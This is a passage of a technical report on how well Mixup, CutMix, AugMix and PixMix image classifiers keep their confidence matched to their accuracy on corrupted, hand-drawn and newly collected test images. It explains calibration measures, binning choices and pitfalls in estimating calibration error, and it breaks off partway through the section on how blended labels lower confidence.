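# Calibration of Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix image classifiers under corruption and dataset shift

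## Background: confidence, calibration and shifted images

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, assigns an image to one class from a fixed list and attaches a probability to its answer. Mixup and CutMix train the network on pairs of images blended together with their labels, while AugMix and PixMix train it on images that are altered or blended but keep their original labels. All four methods change both the network's accuracy and its probabilities. This report is about whether those probabilities still match the accuracy when the test images are noisy, hand-drawn or newly photographed.

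Calibration matters because people base decisions on a classifier's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnosis network, which should hand the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both safeguards fail if the network is confident but wrong, and rain on the lens or a new camera can easily produce images unlike those in the training set.

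### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

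The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is the *confidence*.

If a network with three classes produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0.1 for truck, softmax turns these into 66%, 24% and 10%, so the network predicts "cat" with 66% confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 86%. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, whereas confidence also depends on how much larger it is than the others, so training can change confidence without changing accuracy.

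A classifier is *calibrated* when its confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if rain falls on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. If it falls on only half of those days she is *overconfident*, and if it falls on nine in ten she is *underconfident*. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues write the condition as

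$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

The simplest measure of miscalibration is the *confidence gap*, average confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. A miscalibrated model can still have a gap of zero, because too much confidence on some images can cancel too little on others. Researchers therefore usually report the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average across these groups.

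A model can be calibrated without being accurate. A model that is right 40% of the time and has a confidence of 40% on every picture is calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time at an average confidence of 99% is a far better classifier, but it is overconfident by nine points. With ten equally common classes, a program that ignores the picture and always answers "cat" at 10% confidence has a perfect ECE but is useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn about this kind of trivial solution in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and it is the reason to read any calibration figure next to an accuracy figure.

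Guo and colleagues found that a more accurate network can be worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, the average confidence of a 5-layer LeNet (an early convolutional network) closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to the training loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, higher confidence is the main way left to lower the loss. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly.

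They also saw calibration worsen as networks grew deeper and wider, though they did not claim that size was the cause. They studied the convolutional networks of 2017, and it would be a mistake to assume the pattern holds for current networks. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work by Wiles and colleagues as finding that larger models and larger pretraining datasets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data.

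### The test sets

Almost all the evidence comes from two families of image datasets, CIFAR and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1,000 classes, much larger images and about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. *Clean* test images are unaltered and come from the same source as the training images. *Shifted* images show the same classes but differ in quality, style or source.

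**Corrupted images.** The standard corrupted sets come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took ImageNet's validation images and applied 15 artificial corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
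- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies each of the 15 corruptions at five strengths, or *severities*, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are made the same way from the CIFAR test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption per group, which is why *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists 19 for CIFAR-10-C. The corruptions are not tailored to a particular network, as an attacker's changes would be.

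Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, since success on a blur seen in training is poor evidence of success on an unfamiliar one. Leaving out only the exact test corruptions may be too weak a safeguard, however, because overlaid copies of a slightly displaced picture look much like a blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks without any motion blur and tested them on it. Networks trained with geometric distortions still beat the baseline, the same network trained with only ordinary cropping and flipping, by a wide margin.

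They therefore built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, as measured with a trained network. The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar, also has five severities. It is no harder for a baseline ResNet-50, which has an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. With AugMix, the error is 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on ImageNet-C-bar, so part of AugMix's advantage on ImageNet-C seems to come from its resemblance to the test corruptions. These are error rates, so they don't show whether calibration gains shrink in the same way.

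In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. For ImageNet itself, by contrast, the builders told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". A ResNet-50 has an error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R, against 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Discarding the other 800 logits before the softmax raises the probability of every remaining class, because the denominator has 800 fewer terms. Two calibration figures for ImageNet-R are therefore comparable only if both testers treated those logits the same way.

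ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues collected them for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They ran image searches for "sketch of" plus the class name and removed the wrong results by hand. Where fewer than 50 pictures were left, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classifies only 12% of the sketches correctly.

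**Newly collected photographs.** ImageNet-V2, a replication of ImageNet's validation set, is a mild shift, perhaps a very mild one. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period, with closely matched instructions to annotators. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. The set has three variants, which differ in the share of crowd workers who had to agree that a picture showed its class. Average accuracy drops by 11.8 points on the variant meant to match the original and by 3.2 points on a stricter one, but rises by 2.1 points on the variant made of the most widely agreed pictures. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that the drop may come largely from this selection step, and Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues cite an estimated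 drop of 3.6 points once the bias is corrected.

CIFAR-10.1 is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) picked about 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the large collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The accuracy of common networks fell from about 93% on the original test set to 85% on the new pictures. CIFAR-10.2 is a second reproduction from the same collection, with different annotators.

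ImageNet-A is a much harder test. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded real photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and deleted every one that their ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, along with any for which either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. People recognise an estimated 90% of the 7,500 images in the finished set, but a DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classifies about 2% correctly.

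ImageNet-A is an odd way to measure calibration. When accuracy is close to zero, the gap between average confidence and accuracy nearly equals average confidence, so any model that is less confident overall will look better calibrated, even if it is badly underconfident on clean photographs.

**Images of unknown classes.** All these sets show classes that the network has learned, so every picture has a correct answer. Researchers also test networks on classes they have not learned. They might show a CIFAR-10 network the house numbers of the SVHN dataset, or show an ImageNet network the 2,000 pictures of ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose from outside its 1,000 classes. No prediction can be correct on these images, so confidence cannot be compared with accuracy. Researchers instead measure whether low confidence distinguishes them from images of known classes. A model can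 do well on this test and still be miscalibrated on snowy pictures of trucks. The comparison of Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix below covers known classes only.

### The early evidence that calibration worsens under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, using only random flips and crops as augmentation, and tested both on 16 corruptions at five severities. They compared the plain networks with several methods for improving the predicted probabilities, three of which matter most here. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a single number fitted on held-out clean images. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages many predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random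 starting points.

For each method, Ovadia and colleagues sorted the ECE values from the corrupted versions and reported the quartiles:

| Training data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
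| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On the worst quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 29 points or more. ECE rose with severity, and the authors concluded that the quality of the probabilities declines as the shift grows, whatever the method. Ensembles held up best. Size alone does not seem to be the reason, because plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated at medium and high severities.

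They also concluded that good calibration on clean images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. The clearest example is temperature scaling, which fits a single number to improve calibration. It lowers ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images but loses much of its benefit as the corruption grows. Similarly, in an experiment on handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over the network's weights had the lowest accuracy on clean digits, but its probabilities were the best by a clear margin once the digits were strongly rotated or displaced.

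The study dates from 2019, and its image results come from two residual networks. Its shifted images are all artificially corrupted photographs, with no drawings or newly collected pictures. It also includes none of the four mixing methods. The sizes in the table may well not hold for a network trained with Mixup or PixMix, or for a newer architecture. The warning against inferring calibration on shifted images from calibration on clean ones still applies, because a few counterexamples are enough to refute that inference.

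In the CIFAR-10 rows, the temperature-scaled network has a smaller ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031) but a larger one at the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110). Someone who chose between them on the easy cases would have picked the one that is worse calibrated on the hard cases. Anyone with a baseline network and a second one trained on blended images has the same problem. They must decide which to trust once the images change, usually with only clean images to test on.

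## Measuring calibration error on shifted images

To compare a baseline with a network trained on blended images, a tester runs both on the same shifted images and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy at each shift strength. The calculation involves several choices, and some can change which network appears better calibrated.

For a corrupted set such as CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, the steps are:

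1. Fix the model. Training is over, and any correction to the confidence keeps the value it got from held-out clean images.
2. Run the model on the clean test images and on all 75 corrupted versions. For each image, save the probabilities, whether the prediction was correct, the corruption and the severity.
3. Within each combination of corruption and severity, sort the predictions into bins by confidence.
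4. Compute the calibration error, the accuracy and the confidence gap for each combination.
5. Average over the 15 corruptions at each severity and plot the result against severity, with the clean images at severity 0.

In *AUGMIX*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) plot calibration error on ImageNet-C against corruption severity. Newly collected test sets such as ImageNet-V2 have no severity levels, so each gives a single point.

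In step 1, the corrupted copies of any clean images used to fit a correction can't be used for testing, because the model's confidence has already been adjusted to those pictures. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) set aside 20% of ImageNet's validation images for fitting and left every corrupted version of them out of the test.

### The measures

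Suppose there are $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, $B_1, \dots, B_M$. Write $|B_m|$ for the number of predictions in a bin, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ for their average confidence and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ for the share that are correct. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The standard version uses *equal-width* bins, which divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. With 15 bins, each is about 0.067 wide.

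AdaECE, or adaptive ECE, has the same formula but uses *equal-count* bins. The tester sorts the predictions by confidence and cuts the list into $M$ groups of the same size, so that every weight $|B_m|/n$ equals $1/M$:

$$\text{AdaECE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia et al., 2020) reports adaptive ECE alongside ECE because most of a trained network's predictions fall in the highest-confidence bins, which dominate ECE.

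The RMS (root mean square) calibration error squares the differences before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This is the measure in the AugMix paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues compute it with equal-count bins of 100 predictions each.

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares the whole list of probabilities with the true label, where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others:

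$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

If a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for truck, and the picture shows a cat, its score is $0.34^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.18$. If the picture shows a dog, the score is 1.02. Lower is better for all four measures.

### A worked example

Take an invented model and 1,000 images that fall into three bins:

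| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Part of ECE | Part of squared RMS error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.030 | 0.00150 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.060 | 0.01200 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| All 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.735 | +0.085 | 0.095 | 0.01375 |

The ECE is 0.095. The RMS error is the square root of 0.01375, or 0.117. The confidence gap is +0.085, so the model is overconfident overall. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the 100 underconfident images offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

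With the same bins, the ECE is at least the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy and at most the RMS calibration error. A published ECE below that gap on the same predictions is therefore wrong.

The example also shows that calibration error may account for little of a Brier score. Hendrycks and colleagues decompose a simpler Brier score, which uses only the confidence and whether the prediction was correct. This score equals the squared RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, the average over the bins of accuracy times one minus accuracy. Here the refinement is $0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.2475 = 0.154$ and the whole score is 0.168, so calibration error accounts for only 8% of the score.

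The rest of the Brier score reflects how well the model separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time at a constant confidence of 0.9 scores 0.09 on this version, and one that is right 60% of the time at a constant 0.6 scores 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. An augmentation that makes a network more accurate on noisy images will usually lower its Brier score even if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

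### Equal-width or equal-count bins

Equal-width bins are easy to reproduce, but a network's predictions are spread very unevenly across them. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically contribute most of the ECE. The highest of 15 bins runs from 0.933 to 1, so predictions at 0.94 and 0.999 are averaged together. If the network is underconfident at 0.94 and overconfident at 0.999, the errors cancel, and the ECE can be close to zero for a badly calibrated model.

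Equal-count bins divide the crowded region more finely, but they are wide where predictions are sparse. ECE and AdaECE both give every image the same weight, so they differ only in where the bins begin and end. In the worked example, five equal-count bins of 200 images would combine the 100 images at confidence 0.40 with 100 of the images at 0.70. If those images at 0.70 have the same accuracy as the rest of their group, the mixed bin has a confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.475. The AdaECE is then 0.085, compared with 0.095 for ten bins of 100 images.

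Equal-count bins seem the better choice on balance. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared several estimates with the true error in simulations based on real networks, and equal-count bins were more accurate for every binned measure. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the ranking of correction methods changed much less with equal-count bins. The number of bins is still arbitrary, a limitation that *Socrates Loss* (2026) notes for AdaECE.

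### Why different measures do not share a ranking

A hypothetical second model that is overconfident by exactly 0.10 at every level of confidence would have an ECE and an RMS error of 0.10. It would be worse than the model in the table by ECE (0.100 against 0.095) but better by RMS error (0.100 against 0.117), because squaring gives extra weight to the table's one large difference of 0.20. Neither ranking is wrong, but someone who worries more about a few large errors than many small ones has reason to prefer the RMS error.

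Real networks show the same disagreement. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten networks of one architecture by many variants of calibration error, then measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. Depending on the kind of measure, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and only from 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

They also tested histogram binning, which replaces a network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images in the same confidence bin. On ImageNet, this cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, or 78%. When they computed the error separately for each class, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181, or 19%. Histogram binning corrects almost exactly the error that ECE measures, so ECE overstates how much it improves calibration.

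Published results on blended images use different measures of calibration error, which limits what can be concluded by comparing them. The AugMix paper reports RMS error with 100 predictions per bin, Ovadia and colleagues report ECE, and Minderer and colleagues report ECE with 100 equal-count bins. An RMS error of 8% in one paper and an ECE of 10% in another do not show that the first model is better calibrated. It is safer to compare methods within each paper and then check whether the differences go in the same direction across papers.

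The Brier score doesn't require choosing bins, but as *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) notes, it also measures how well the model fits the data. One sensible approach is to report it alongside ECE, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) does for 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. Another is used by Minderer and colleagues, who fit a straight line that predicts the Brier score from the error rate, then check which models score better or worse than the line predicts.

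### The sign of the gap

ECE, AdaECE and RMS error all discard the direction of miscalibration. Swapping the confidence and accuracy columns in the worked example gives a model with an accuracy of 0.82 and an average confidence of 0.735. As long as its three groups stay in separate bins, its ECE is still 0.095 and its RMS error is still 0.117, but its gap is −0.085 instead of 0.085.

A temperature above 1 corrects the overconfident model by shrinking its logits, and a temperature below 1 corrects the underconfident model by enlarging them. The wrong correction would make either model's calibration worse. If a hospital sends all low-confidence cases to a doctor, it will send too few with an overconfident model and too many with an underconfident one.

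Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* that on clean CIFAR-100 images, only the networks trained with Mixup were underconfident. Stronger corruption tends to make networks overconfident, so a Mixup network's calibration error can fall and then rise with severity. A plot of ECE alone doesn't distinguish the underconfidence before the dip from the overconfidence after it, but a plot of the signed gap between confidence and accuracy shows the change as a zero crossing.

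Conventions for the sign differ. Wen and colleagues plot accuracy minus confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence in their figures and overconfidence here.

The gap still can't replace ECE, because overconfidence on some predictions cancels underconfidence on others. A *reliability diagram*, which plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence, shows where these errors are. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that most bars lie below the diagonal for an overconfident network and above it for an underconfident one.

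### What goes wrong when severities are pooled

A single ECE computed over all the corrupted images uses a very large sample, but it can understate calibration error because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 on every image, with an accuracy of 0.90 at severity 1 and 0.70 at severity 5. The ECE is 0.10 at each severity. If the two severities have equally many images, the merged set has an accuracy of 0.80 and an ECE of zero.

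The cancellation is complete here because all the images fall in the same bin. If a model lowered its confidence on the harder images, they would spread over other bins and less would cancel.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, measured the effect on ImageNet-C, using 200 of the classes. They treated the clean images and each combination of corruption and severity as a separate *domain*. One set of tests covered the clean images and severities 1 and 5, which makes 31 domains. They fitted a single temperature to half of these images, merged, and measured ECE on the other half in two ways:

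| Network | ECE on merged images | Average of the ECEs of single domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, no correction | 5.40% | 7.36% |
| ResNet-50, one temperature | 1.09% | 5.80% |
| BiT-M-R50, no correction | 0.90% | 6.93% |

The temperature removes four fifths of the ResNet-50's calibration error when the error is measured on the merged images, but only about a fifth when it is averaged over domains. The BiT network, a ResNet pretrained on a larger dataset, looks almost perfectly calibrated on merged images without any correction, yet its calibration error is about seven points on a typical domain. A deployed camera records one kind of weather at a time, so the average over domains is much closer to the error its owner will see in use.

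Part of the difference between the columns is probably an artefact of small bins, which inflate the ECE. Each domain has about 5,000 test images in 100 bins, or 50 per bin on average. Most of the hidden error is real, however. Yu and colleagues also report the average absolute confidence gap per domain, which is computed without bins, and it is 4.74 points for the ResNet-50 with one temperature and 6.08 for the uncorrected BiT network.

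Merging the 15 corruptions at a single severity can also hide miscalibration, though to a lesser extent, because a network may be overconfident on noise and underconfident on changed brightness, and these errors can cancel. The procedure therefore computes the error for each combination of corruption and severity before averaging. The average can still hide a single corruption on which the model is badly calibrated, so the worst value, or quartiles like those of Ovadia and colleagues, should be reported with it.

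### Small samples and repeated training

Minderer and colleagues explain that binned estimates have two opposite biases. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out, which makes the estimate too low. But when a bin holds only a few images, the observed accuracy will differ from the confidence by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated. This makes the estimate too high, because absolute or squared differences can't average out to zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* accordingly found that the bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models.

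For the squared difference in a bin of $n_i$ images, Minderer and colleagues derive the upward bias as

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the confidence and $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If all images in the bin have the same confidence, this reduces to $a(1-a)/n_i$, with $a$ the true accuracy. Now take a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy in every bin and 100 images per bin. At an accuracy of 0.95 its RMS error will come out at about 0.022, and at an accuracy of 0.60 at about 0.049. So calibration can seem to get worse as corruption lowers accuracy, even when nothing has changed except the noise in the estimate. A more accurate network has a head start for the same reason.

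The bias can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks of different accuracy on 40,000 clean ImageNet images. The more accurate networks had higher ECE with 15 bins (2,667 images per bin) but lower ECE with 5,000 bins (8 images per bin).

Comparing ECE across test sets requires care when one set is small. With 100 equal-count bins, CIFAR-10.1 has only about 20 images per bin, while the CIFAR-10 test set has 100. A fair comparison uses the same number of images per bin on both sets and, ideally, the same number of images overall. Simulation can also estimate how much error chance alone would produce. Each image is randomly labeled "correct" with a probability equal to the model's confidence and "wrong" otherwise, and ECE is computed on these simulated results. Repeating this many times gives the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model with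 the same confidences.

Calibration error varies between training runs of the same recipe because the random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the images. Testing on more images does not remove this variation. *AdaFocal* (2022), which proposes a loss function for better calibration, reports the mean and standard deviation of ECE over five seeds. Wen and colleagues average their results over three or five seeds.

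Suppose that over five runs each, the baseline has a mean ECE of 0.120 and the network trained on blended images has a mean of 0.110, both with a standard deviation of 0.010. The standard error of the difference is about 0.006, so an advantage of 0.010 could well be due to chance. Testing on 75 corrupted versions does not replace additional runs, because the versions all come from the same photographs and test the same network.

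### ImageNet-R: 1,000 classes or 200

ImageNet-R contains only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a tester can apply the softmax to all 1,000 logits or only to those 200. Minderer and colleagues keep only the logits for the classes present, for both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and describe this as the usual practice.

The earlier three-class network, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0.1 for truck, had 66% confidence in "cat". If the test set has no trucks and the tester drops that logit, the confidence rises to $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 73\%$, even though the picture and the network haven't changed.

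With 800 dropped classes the effect can be much larger. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 8 and all 999 others have a logit of 2. The confidence is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 999\,e^2} = 0.29 \quad\text{over 1,000 classes,}\qquad \frac{e^8}{e^8 + 199\,e^2} = 0.67 \quad\text{over 200.}$$

If half of such predictions are correct, the network is underconfident by 21 points with the full softmax and overconfident by 17 points with the reduced one. Real logits are less uniform, and the two confidences nearly agree when one class has a much higher logit than all the others. The choice of softmax matters most on drawings that are hard to classify, which are the ones the test is meant for, because many classes tend to have logits close to the highest.

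Accuracy can change too. If "truck" has the largest logit for a picture of a dog, the full softmax gives a wrong answer, but dropping the truck logit may make "dog" the top prediction.

The 200-class version allows comparison with most published figures. The 1,000-class version is closer to deployment if the network will have to choose among all its classes because the 800 absent ones can't be ruled out beforehand. Reporting both takes almost no extra work once the logits are saved.

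### What a reported result must state

- the network, its training augmentation and any correction to its confidence, including the images used to fit that correction
- the test set, its size, and the corruptions and severities included
- the measure, the type of bins and their number
- accuracy and the signed confidence gap next to each calibration error, with the sign convention
- whether the error is an average over separate corruptions and severities or comes from merged images
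- for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the classes included in the softmax
- the number of training runs and the spread between them

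## Training with Mixup, CutMix, AugMix or PixMix

Mixup and CutMix are *label-mixing* methods, which train the network on labels such as "75% cat, 25% truck". AugMix and PixMix are *label-preserving* methods, so a distorted image of a cat is still labelled "cat". Both kinds can improve calibration, for different reasons.

| Method | What it blends into a training image | Label | Typical settings |
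| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixup | a second training image, over the whole picture | mixed by weight | α of 0.1 to 0.4 on ImageNet, 1 on CIFAR |
| CutMix | a rectangular patch of a second training image | mixed by area | α = 1 |
| AugMix | altered copies of the same image | unchanged | 3 chains of 1 to 3 operations, α = 1 |
| PixMix | altered copies, fractals and feature visualizations | unchanged | up to 4 rounds, β = 3 on CIFAR, 4 on ImageNet |

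### Mixup and CutMix

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on weighted averages of two images. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the blended image and label are

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A label is a list of probabilities, one per class. With the classes cat, dog and truck, a picture of a cat has the label (1, 0, 0). If Mixup blends a cat picture with a truck picture using a mixing weight λ of 0.7, each pixel in the new picture is 0.7 times the cat pixel plus 0.3 times the truck pixel, and the new label is (0.7, 0, 0.3).

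A training step adds only a few lines of code:

1. Take a batch of images and draw λ from the distribution Beta(α, α).
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch and blend each image and label with its counterpart in the copy.
3. Compute the loss against the blended labels and update the network.

The setting α controls how strongly the images mix. At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Smaller settings make values of λ near 0 or 1 more likely, and as α approaches 0, Mixup becomes ordinary training. At α = 0.2, the weaker image contributes less than 1% in about 42% of blends, compared with 2% at α = 1.

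On ImageNet, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that α between 0.1 and 0.4 lowered the error and that large values made the network underfit. They used α = 1 on CIFAR. Mixup needs long training. It lowered the ImageNet error of a ResNet-50 by only 0.2 points after 90 epochs, but by 1.5 points after 200.

The original mixup experiments used partner images drawn at random from all classes. The recent tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the partner as a neighbouring image, which is a different and apparently weaker method. In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, random partners gave an error of 4.24% and near neighbours gave 4.98%.

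Mixup worked best with a weak weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Its CIFAR-10 error was 4.24% with a decay of 0.0001 and 4.68% with 0.0005. The baseline did better with the stronger setting. The AugMix and PixMix papers follow this practice and give Mixup a weaker decay than every other method. That is fair for comparing accuracy, but weight decay also affects calibration, so their Mixup results reflect both Mixup and the weaker decay.

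CutMix leaves the pixels of both images sharp. It pastes a rectangle from one image onto another:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is the share of the picture that still shows $x_i$. If a 16-by-16 patch of a truck picture covers a quarter of a 32-by-32 cat picture, the label is 75% cat and 25% truck. Area is a crude guide to content, since the truck patch may contain only sky and still count for 25% of the label. *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes CutMix as a combination of Mixup and Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out part of an image.

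### How blended labels teach lower confidence

When the two images belong to different classes, the largest entry in the label is the larger of λ and 1 − λ. Its average is

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\alpha\, 4^{\alpha}\, B(\alpha,\alpha)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For Mixup this gives:

| α | Average larger weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
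| very large | 0.50 |

When Mixup combines two images of the same class, the label stays at 1 for that class. Such pairs make up a tenth of random pairs on CIFAR-10 and one in a thousand on ImageNet. At α = 1, the largest label entry therefore averages 0.775 over all CIFAR-10 pairs. CutMix labels are about equally soft if the patch sizes follow the same distribution, although patches that extend past the edge of the image are cropped.

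The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the label. For a blended image labelled 75% cat and 25% truck, the loss is 0.56 if the network predicts exactly those probabilities and 1.16 if it predicts 99% cat and 1% truck. With an ordinary label of 100% cat, raising the predicted probability of cat from 75% to 99% would instead lower the loss from 0.29 to 0.01.

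The best logit gap between "cat" and "truck" for this blend is ln 3, or about 1.1. With an ordinary label, a larger gap always lowers the loss, and Guo and colleagues blamed this for overconfidence. With a blended label, the loss on the blended image rises once the gap exceeds its best value.

### From blended images to clean ones

Soft labels on blended training images do not by themselves imply lower confidence on test images, which aren't blended. A network that could infer the mixing weight λ from an image would give 75% to a 75% blend and still give 100% to a clean photograph.

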